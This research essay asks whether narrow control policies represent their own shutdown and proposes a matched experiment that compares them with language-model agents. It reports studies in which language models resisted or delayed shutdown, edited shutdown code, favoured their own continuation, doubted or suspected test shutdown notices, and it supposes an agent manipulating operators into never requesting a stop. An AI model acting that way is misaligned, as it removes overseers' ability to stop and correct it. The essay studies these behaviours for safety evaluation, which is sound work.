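Some narrow policies store facts that they never receive as inputs. The best-known evidence comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), in which OpenAI's robotics team trained recurrent policies in simulators that varied properties such as the cube's size and mass and the strength of gravity. The policies did not receive these values as inputs. A small neural network then predicted from a policy's memory whether each value was above or below average.

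The guesses were close to chance at the start of a run. Accuracy soon rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. OpenAI suggests that size matters more to the task than mass. Among four policies that turned a plain block, accuracy for the block's size rose from 68% to 83% as the training simulators became more varied.

A tank policy might follow the same pattern. A probe might find only a weak trace of takeovers in a policy that controls just the steam valve, and a clearer one in a policy that can compensate by adjusting the inflow, especially if the simulator includes many kinds of takeover.

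Another experiment in the study is closer to a plant controller losing a valve. In 10,000 simulated trials, OpenAI let the hand flip the cube ten times and then disabled a random joint. The failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, although the policy's weights were fixed. Performance never quite matched that of hands that had started with a broken joint. OpenAI suggests that the policy's memory may have stayed fixed on what it had stored earlier, or that there may have been too little time to adjust.

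So a narrow policy can adapt to a partial loss of control during a single run. But the team did not probe the memory for information about the broken joint, so the result doesn't show whether some internal state represented the loss or the policy adjusted in a more diffuse way. Wiping the memory made the next flips slower, which shows that the policy was using its memory but not which information in it mattered.

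### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) carried out both steps on a recurrent network, reading the information and then changing it. The network was trained on 250 million moves of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an 8-by-8 grid. It had no built-in model of the game.

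For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that the agent would not step onto it again. Another predicted how the agent would next push a box off the square. Both probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer and did far better than probes that used the board itself.

Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares along the short route, and a direction pointing down the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% with random directions. Boxes took the long route in 80.6% of cases, against 4.1% with random directions. The random results for the agent's route varied widely,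 with a standard deviation of 38 points.

The Sokoban result is strong evidence that a network trained on one game can represent its own future moves and act on that representation. This makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that a plant policy has an internal state that predicts loss of control. The Sokoban network sees the whole board, and nobody interrupts it. The "never" label means that the agent won't return to a square, not that it will stop acting.

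Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) later applied similar methods to other recurrent policies in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained agents on mazes and simple video games, and found that an agent's memory settles into a repeating loop once it has solved a level. When they gave maze agents only the parts of that memory most closely tied to behaviour and randomised the rest, the agents typically settled on the best route in about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the parts tied to behaviour removed this advantage.

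After a small disturbance, the memory soon returned to its loop. If a tank policy's memory behaved this way, the trace of a brief takeover would fade unless keeping it had been useful in training. But Li and colleagues tested only tasks divided into episodes, and a policy that runs a tank continuously may behave differently.

### What reward teaches about a switch

The wiring of a switch could affect whether a policy learns to represent the switch's position. Suppose the tank's console has a single button that toggles between manual and automatic, and the policy's input shows a pulse at each press. To track the mode, the policy has to remember whether the number of presses is odd or even. If there are separate buttons for manual and automatic, it only has to remember which one was pressed last.

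Two of Allchin's tasks have this structure. With PPO, agents that needed only the last symbol reached 97% of the best possible success rate, and a probe recovered most of the state information. Agents that had to track parity reached about 80%, compared with 67% for random play, and the probe's accuracy was 13 to 20 points above the baseline, out of a possible 46. The network was large enough to store the answer, but agents trained on reward alone often didn't learn to do so.

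The pattern also held when Allchin tested 103 random machines in which, as with the toggle, no symbol ever erases the difference between two states. Trained agents failed to recover the state in 86 of them, compared with 20 of 50 other machines. In a five-state counting task, showing the agent the true state on 10% of steps raised its success to 90% of the best possible. An intermittent mode signal might likewise be enough for a plant policy. Allchin's agents received a reward only at the end of each run, so a tank policy that earns reward every minute might learn the toggle more easily.

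### The good regulator theorem

Some theorists have argued that probes are unnecessary because competent control already implies a model. The title of a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If so, a policy that copes well with takeovers would have to model them.

The theorem is much weaker than its title. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) summarises it, the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and tries to make outcomes as predictable as possible by minimising their entropy. Among the best regulators, the simplest assign a single action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call that assignment a model. For the tank, it could be a list that pairs each combination of temperature and steam pressure with a valve position.

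The Good Regulator theorem would count a controller that always left a valve half open as a "model" if that setting happened to be right in every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models*, and don't accept a fixed rule for choosing actions as meaningful evidence of a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper he has seen. His repaired version adds an information bottleneck. Under further conditions, a regulator that must compress its observations into limited memory can be forced to build a real model. A recurrent tank policy has such a bottleneck, but a policy that reads only the current temperature doesn't, because it has nothing to compress.

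The tank policy also fails the original theorem's first assumption, because it reads one temperature and not the whole state.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop that assumption. They prove that if a controller can keep a system within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. The observer first chooses a set $R$ of combined controller and environment states that lies within the limits and that the system never leaves. When the controller is in state $x$, its attributed belief is that the environment is in one of the states

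$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

These beliefs can be trivial. Even a doorstop qualifies, with the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in the acceptable set.

Under the theorem, the belief about shutdown that an observer attributes to a policy depends on the observer's $R$. Suppose the environment includes a filing cabinet that may or may not contain a retirement order, and that its contents neither change nor affect the tank. If $R$ allows for both possibilities, the observer attributes to the policy the belief that there may or may not be an order. If $R$ includes only states with an empty cabinet, the attributed belief is that there is no order. The policy moves the valve identically under both interpretations. Virgo and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer, so their theorem cannot settle whether a policy represents its shutdown.

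### World models and many goals

Richens and colleagues prove something more substantial. Their agent receives a goal along with the state of the world, and a goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. If it achieves every goal of up to $n$ steps at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, then its choices alone reveal the probability $P$ of any transition in its world, with an error of at most

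$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses either-or goals. In a constructed version of the tank, takeovers are temporary and each minute of hot running has a 5% chance of causing one. The agent must bet either that at most $k$ of 100 such minutes will bring a takeover or that more than $k$ will. As $k$ increases, a good agent switches from the second bet to the first at around five, and this switching point can be used to estimate the 5% chance. With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of 101 steps, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 3 percentage points.

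An ordinary tank policy doesn't meet the conditions:

- **Many goals.** The policy has one fixed objective and takes no goal as input. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about these probabilities. The tank policy may look further ahead than that, but with a single objective the main theorem does not cover it.
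- **No permanent endings.** Every state must be reachable from every other. A temporary switch to manual can satisfy this, but a permanent replacement cannot.
- **Full observation.** The agent must observe the complete state, which for the tank would include the operator's switch.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the third condition, but only when goals refer to the true state of the world. When goals refer to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The tank's reward depends on a measured temperature, so its objective is closer to a goal about observations.

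An earlier theorem concerns varied environments rather than varied goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, shows that an agent that performs well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The robot-hand results fit the same general idea. Engineers who train policies on a digital twin often vary its conditions, but if they varied only the steam pressure, the theorem would give no reason to expect a policy to model what causes takeovers. It would give some reason if they also varied those causes and the policy performed close to the best possible after every such change.

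A policy that fails these conditions may still have a world model, but its good performance doesn't guarantee one. Richens and colleagues point out that even where the 2025 theorem applies, it proves that the policy contains a world model but doesn't prove that the agent uses it to plan.

### What makes a stop the policy's own

A policy could predict that the steam valve will stop responding without representing this as something that happens to itself. If its only input is a temperature, that input doesn't distinguish the policy from the plant, so a takeover and a drop in steam pressure both appear only as changes in how the tank behaves.

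A record of its own commands gives the policy a minimal way to distinguish its actions from outside control. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) explains that an agent should treat its actions differently from its observations because it sets the actions itself and so learns nothing new about the world from them. A readback that differs from the policy's last command can therefore reveal a takeover.

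A policy that reads the temperatures and valve commands of two identical tanks but controls only tank A could learn which command follows from its own calculations, and respond differently depending on which one loses its effect. In a rudimentary sense, it would then distinguish its own shutdown from another. Engineers could test this by switching the wiring during a run so that the policy controls tank B. If the internal state that signals lost control then responds to tank B's valve, it tracks what the policy controls. If it still responds to tank A's, it probably tracks a fixed position in the input list.

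Even the first result would be about a valve, not the policy's existence. If engineers replaced the policy with an exact copy on another computer, the same commands would have the same effects, and no reading would reveal the change. To represent the replacement as its own ending, the policy would need information about which computer or program was running, and plant data don't normally include it.

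The boundary of the controller is also partly a matter of choice, as Virgo and colleagues argue for agents in general. A switch to manual happens inside the controller if an engineer counts the software block that drives the valve as part of it, and in the controller's surroundings otherwise.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent without mentioning a self, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone rewires the steam valve so that commands to open it close it. A frozen tank policy without memory would keep sending the open command when the tank was cold, making the tank colder. Retraining would produce a different policy. By this definition, the policy together with its training process qualifies as an agent far more clearly than the frozen policy alone. The adaptation to takeovers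 may likewise belong to the training process, leaving only a habit in the finished policy. The robot hand is an intermediate case because its memory allowed it to adapt to a broken joint without retraining.

### Whether the difference matters

An engineer might reply that the question makes no practical difference, because if two policies send the same commands in every situation, the plant runs identically whether or not one of them has a concept of its own shutdown.

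That is right for policies that match in *every* situation, but engineers can test only some situations. Suppose one tank policy tracks valve mismatch and another predicts loss of control, and they behave identically in a simulator where the readback never fails. If the position sensor then breaks at the plant while the valve still works, the first policy cuts the inflow unnecessarily and the second leaves it unchanged. A probe combined with an intervention could have revealed this difference beforehand.

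In nine tasks where agents performed visibly below the best possible level, Allchin found that the probes' accuracy ranged from 3 to 65 points above the baseline, even though the agents behaved much the same. Some agents lacked the hidden information and might need better inputs. Others had it but still acted poorly, so they might need better training in how to act.

The objection is stronger when applied to the distinction between predicting loss of control and having a concept of one's own operation ending. If a plant policy is only ever stopped by a switch to manual control, the same internal state would serve for both, and experiments limited to such stops could not distinguish the two.

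## How to compare a narrow controller with a language-model agent

Language models have interfered with their own shutdown in published experiments. The most obvious way to compare a narrow controller with them would not show whether the controller can perceive or represent its own shutdown.

### Why the obvious comparison fails

Suppose researchers put a language-model agent and the heated tank's policy on the same simulated plant, schedule a shutdown for each, and watch which one tries to prevent it. The language model's prompt includes a notice of the shutdown, and its tools can edit the program that carries it out. The tank policy has only its temperature reading and its steam valve, and neither is connected to the schedule.

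The tank policy will therefore score zero, which the researchers could have predicted without running the test. Comparing Palisade Research's robot experiment with a narrow patrol policy would create the same mismatch, because the robot's language model could see the shutdown button and change the code behind it. These comparisons change the kind of controller, its information and its control over the shutdown all at once, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to any one of them.

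Existing comparisons don't show how narrow controllers and language-model agents differ in their response to a stop. *ControlHarbor* (2026) tests controllers that AI agents wrote as code against reinforcement-learning policies under the same disturbances, and notes that researchers rarely grade the two on the same random seeds, but it measures only how well they control. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained both reinforcement-learning agents and language models with a reward meant to make them neutral about when they stop. But the reinforcement-learning agents moved on a grid while the language models gave written answers, and these tasks are too different to compare rates directly.

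### One plant and sixteen combinations

A matched experiment would vary the controller, the observation channel and the authority over the stop separately. Two controllers, four channels and two levels of authority give sixteen combinations.

The simulated acetone plant in OperAItor would be a good starting point, because Vyas and Mercangöz have released the simulator and its fault scenarios. Every five minutes, each controller would receive the same readings and choose setpoints for the same ordinary control loops. In the distillation column comparison, Rosenthal similarly used the same plant, level control, scenarios and seeds for every configuration.

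The simulator would need to be changed so that the plant keeps running after the controller being tested stops. Currently, six of its eleven interlocks end the run when they act, and so does a numerical failure, so the plant and the agent stop together. In the matched experiment, a fixed conventional controller would take over and run the plant for another two hours. Stops would come at random times, unrelated to the process, so that ordinary readings could not reveal them.

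| Channel | Narrow policy's input | Language model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Process variables only | Plant readings | The same readings, with headings |
| Mode signal | Readings, plus 0 for manual or 1 for automatic | The same, under the heading "loop mode" |
| Countdown | Readings, plus minutes until the stop | The same, under the heading "minutes to stop" |
| Notice | Readings, plus numbers that stand for a sentence | Readings, plus the sentence |

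At the lower level of authority, the controller cannot affect the stop. At the higher level, it can delay the stop by an hour by writing to a tag, but doing so incurs a penalty. The narrow policy can learn the tag's effect by trial and error in training, whereas the language model needs either a description of the tag or a record of earlier writes and their effects.

The language model that receives only process variables has general knowledge about shutdowns but has not been told about this one. If it acts the same before a stop as at other times, its general knowledge alone was not enough to change its actions.

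The narrow policy with a mode signal and a delay tag may learn to postpone stops, but it shouldn't write to the tag more often just before a stop, because the mode signal gives no warning. If the policy did write more often then, the simulator would be leaking information about upcoming stops.

Vyas and Mercangöz froze the simulated plant while the language model was deciding. The comparison should freeze the plant while either controller is deciding, because otherwise a slow answer could change the process or postpone the handover.

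### Turning a sentence into numbers

The shutdown notice is the hardest input to match between the two systems. Engineers could encode a sentence for the narrow policy in several ways, and each would give the policy a different amount of information.

The simplest input is a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the shift log mentions the controller's replacement. To set the flag, someone has to read the log and pick out the relevant sentence, which is most of what a language model would have done.

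An arbitrary code provides much less information. "A new controller takes over on Friday" might be number 17 and "Pump B is back from repair" number 18. The policy has to learn from outcomes which codes precede a stop, and it can infer nothing from the code for a sentence that never appeared in training.

An embedding lies between the two. A text encoder converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A policy trained on some wordings might then respond correctly to others. But the encoder learned those similarities from a large body of text, so the policy uses some of the same prior knowledge as the language model. It is therefore doubtful whether the policy still counts as narrow.

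In a hypothetical test, engineers write 40 stop notices and 40 unrelated log entries, train the narrow policy on 30 of each, and keep the other 10 of each for testing. The flag would work on every new notice, because an engineer has already classified it. The arbitrary code should do no better than guessing. The embedding's advantage over the arbitrary code would measure how much the knowledge in the embedding helps.

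The language model needs the reverse test. Its prompt could contain a made-up status word, "velk", and a history in which a stop always followed that word. This keeps the statistical connection with shutdown but removes the word's meaning, so the model is in roughly the same position as a policy that receives an arbitrary code.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is the change in action when only the shutdown signal changes. Researchers save the simulator at some moment, together with the controller's memory, and make two copies that differ only in the signal. If $a_i(1)$ is the controller's action in copy pair $i$ with the signal on and $a_i(0)$ its action with the signal off, the average size of the change is

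$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i(1) - a_i(0)|.$$

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so $E$ would be above zero even if the signal had no effect. Researchers should also compare pairs of identical copies. If a setpoint typically differs by 0.5 °C between identical copies and by 0.8 °C when the signal changes, only the extra 0.3 °C is evidence of an effect.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, use a related method for software agents. They cut recorded work sessions short at ten sampled points, insert a shutdown request and record the agent's response. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, six wordings and 50 tasks from each of three collections. The method would also work on logs from a simulated plant. However, Biyani and colleagues note that it tests only how an agent responds to a shutdown request. An agent that manipulated its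 operator into never making the request would pass.

The matched experiment therefore also needs to measure delay, which is the stopping time in a run with the tag working minus the stopping time in an otherwise identical run with the tag disconnected. A second series of runs could use scripted operators who respond to the process, to measure how often they stop each controller at all.

Delay matters more if the controller gives up reward for it. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) includes a prompt that offers a language model 1, 2 or 3 points, but choosing 3 brings a shutdown of a stated length. A model that chooses 2 gives up a point, possibly to avoid the shutdown. A companion prompt replaces the shutdown with a period of human oversight, which helps show whether the shutdown itself affects the choice.

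On the plant, researchers could raise the penalty for a write until the controller stopped making it. The narrow policy would need the penalty as an input during training, or a separate training run for each penalty level. Training can change this kind of behaviour in language models too. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a test in which models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the neutrality reward lowered the share of answers in which the model paid by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain.

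The last measure is the quality of the handover. The incoming conventional controller should always start with a bumpless transfer, so that any later disturbance comes from how the outgoing controller left the plant. The total error over the next two hours would distinguish a controller that spent ten extra minutes cooling the tank from one that spent them overheating the coil.

Total reward would be a misleading score because a controller can raise it just by staying on longer. Thornley's *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* separates how well an agent pursues its goal within runs of a given length from how it chooses between lengths. On the plant, scoring performance within runs of a given length would measure control skill without rewarding the controller for delaying shutdown.

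### Trips, faults and other explanations

A controller might react to a shutdown notice only because the message is unusual. An experimenter could test for this by telling it, in a comparison prompt with nearly the same wording, that the controller of a neighbouring column will be replaced.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, similarly vary whether the model itself is at risk. They ask a language model whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one, first with the model as the system in use and then as its proposed successor. They count a scenario as biased if the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%.

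A low rate did not always reflect good judgement. In another test by Migliarini and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower published scores. The plant experiment should therefore include cases where a short delay is right, such as a stop scheduled when nobody is ready to take over.

The comparison needs a separate control condition for equipment faults. OperAItor's simulator keeps a loop's original request separate from the command that reaches the equipment, and it includes 18 kinds of fault. Researchers could record the valve positions during an operator's takeover and replay them as a fault. A controller that receives only process variables would get the same readings in both cases. If it still behaved the same way when given a mode signal that distinguished the two, it would be responding to the loss of the valve rather than to the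 operator.

Plant trips should be a separate outcome. Deleting every run with a trip would bias the comparison, because a controller that delayed its shutdown might also cause more trips.

Differences in control skill are harder to remove. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compares conventional, reinforcement-learning and language-model controllers on one digital twin. The language-model controllers varied widely in error, and the best one performed much like the conventional controller. Rosenthal's supervisor was better than the conventional controller at one task and worse at another, so matching two controllers on a single score would not make them equally skilled.

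It is better to compare each controller with itself. If $Y$ is the delay in minutes, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (Y_{\text{LM, signal}} - Y_{\text{LM, no signal}}) - (Y_{\text{narrow, signal}} - Y_{\text{narrow, no signal}}).$$

Poor control adds little to $D$ when it occurs both with and without the signal. The subtraction doesn't remove every effect of poor control, however, because a controller that can barely hold a temperature has no capacity left to prepare for a stop. Researchers could check for this effect by including half-trained narrow policies and weaker language models.

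A language model may also doubt that a shutdown notice is real. In their main experiment, Biyani and colleagues let their agents check the signature on a shutdown request, and Fable 5 failed to comply 0% of the time and Qwen 3.8 27B 11.7%. In earlier runs without that check, on a set of command-line tasks, the rates were 23% and 47.5%. A narrow policy can discount a flag only if the flag was unreliable in training, so the experiment should make the signal equally reliable for both controllers and tell the language model how reliable it is.

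Language models may also suspect that they are being tested. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in Google DeepMind's version of the maths test, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of cases. When it was warned about shutdown in advance, there were fewer failures, but it raised this question in 89% of them. A narrow policy may adapt to quirks of its simulator, but it has no comparable suspicion to control for.

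### How many trials

If a controller never delays its shutdown in 100 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is again about 3%. At that rate $p$, 100 trials without a delay would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05.$$

When the number of trials $n$ is large, the bound is close to $3/n$, so it takes about 300 trials without a delay to rule out a delay rate above 1%. A controller that delays 1% of its stops has more than a one-in-three chance of showing no delays in 100 trials.

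Small samples also leave wide uncertainty when events do occur. Palisade Research observed shutdown resistance in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. It observed resistance in 52 of 100 simulated trials, for an interval of about 42% to 62%. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in three.

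These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs often aren't independent. Suppose researchers train five narrow policies and test each one twenty times without seeing a delay. If each policy either always or never delays, repeat tests of the same policy add no information after the first, so the result is equivalent to zero delays in five trials. The upper bound on the share of training runs that produce a delaying policy is then about 45%, rather than 3%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 policies, each trained from a different random seed. This should be feasible because small tank policies take little compute to train.

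A language model's weights are normally fixed before the experiment, so the experiment needs to vary the prompts. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on recorded developer sessions, the overall rate of non-compliance was 1.4%, but Qwen's rate was 18.2% when the request was a plain instruction to stop. Repeating one wording a thousand times would have given a precise rate for that wording but little information about the others. Migliarini and colleagues built their scenarios from 23 system prompts, 29 user prompts and 55 ways of asking for a decision.

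Another result from Biyani and colleagues shows how much the unit of counting matters. Without the signature check, Grok 4.6 complied with all 300 requests on one set of coding tasks, but those requests combined 50 tasks with six wordings.

| What counts as one independent trial | Trials without an event | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each response | 300 | 1% |
| Each task | 50 | 6% |
| Each wording | 6 | 39% |

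The last row is the worst case, in which a model either always or never resists a given wording. Biyani and colleagues report an interval of 0% to 0% for this result because they resampled the observed tasks, and resampling zeros produces only zeros. An exact bound is safer when no events are observed.

Comparing two changes also takes more data than measuring one rate. With rates near 50% and 100 independent trials in each of the four groups that make up $D$, the margin of error for $D$ is about 20 percentage points, and with 1,000 trials in each group it is about 6.

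### What a null result could mean

Some null results are useful only as checks. For example, a narrow policy that receives process variables but no tag should not respond to a randomly timed stop. If it does, the simulator has a mistake.

A null result would be more interesting if the policy had a countdown to the stop and a working tag to postpone it, but it could still have ordinary causes. Stops might have been too rare in training, the penalty for writing to the tag might have been too large, or the algorithm might ignore overrides. Researchers could test for these by training a second policy on a task where the same input announces a feed failure, the same tag postpones it, and the failure reduces reward as much as a stop does. If the policies learned to postpone feed failures but not stops, the cause would probably be specific to how the simulator handled stops. If they learned neither,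 the training was probably too weak to support any conclusion.

A language model that carries on as before after a shutdown notice might have overlooked the notice, or understood it and complied. Without affecting the original run, researchers could copy it and ask the model in the copy when it expects to stop. A correct answer would rule out the possibility that the model overlooked the notice.

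Null results may also go unnoticed. Uuk and colleagues think their own review probably contains too many striking positive findings because null results attract less attention. Fixing the combinations, measures and sample sizes in advance would help, as would publishing all sixteen results. A second simulated plant would be worth the extra work, since Thorstad's warning about drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task would also apply here.

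### Whether the comparison is worth making

The reason to run the experiment is that it isolates the effect of information. Only the signal or the tag changes within each controller, so any difference in behaviour must come from that change or from chance. The results would also help show whether narrow controllers and language models differ in degree or in kind. If they differ mainly in inputs and training, a narrow policy with a countdown and a tag should be able to delay its stops as readily as a language model with a written notice and the same tag. If prior knowledge also matters independently, the language model should respond sensibly to notices with unplanned wording, while the narrow policy with arbitrary codes should not.

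Critics can object that training and prompting are too different to match. The narrow policy might go through 10,000 simulated stops, each of which reduces its reward. The language model has been through none at this plant, but its developers have trained it to follow instructions. Its objective is a sentence, and Google DeepMind's results show how much a change in wording can affect compliance. Researchers could produce almost any gap between the two controllers by choosing the number of training stops for one and the wording for the other.

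Training the language model further on the same simulator, with the same reward, would answer part of this objection. But the model would still have its earlier training, and it would no longer be the kind of agent that Rosenthal or Vyas and Mercangöz tested. Researchers could instead report how the narrow policy's response grows with the number of stops in its training, and how the language model's response varies across wordings, without reducing either to a single number.

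The critics are right that $D$ can't serve as a general measure of how much more one kind of controller resists shutdown, because no choice of training stops and wordings is neutral. Their objection is weaker against the comparisons within each controller, which can still show what information and authority each one needs before a coming stop changes its actions. The matched design may not matter to an engineer choosing between two products, who would learn more by testing each with the inputs and outputs it would have at the plant.
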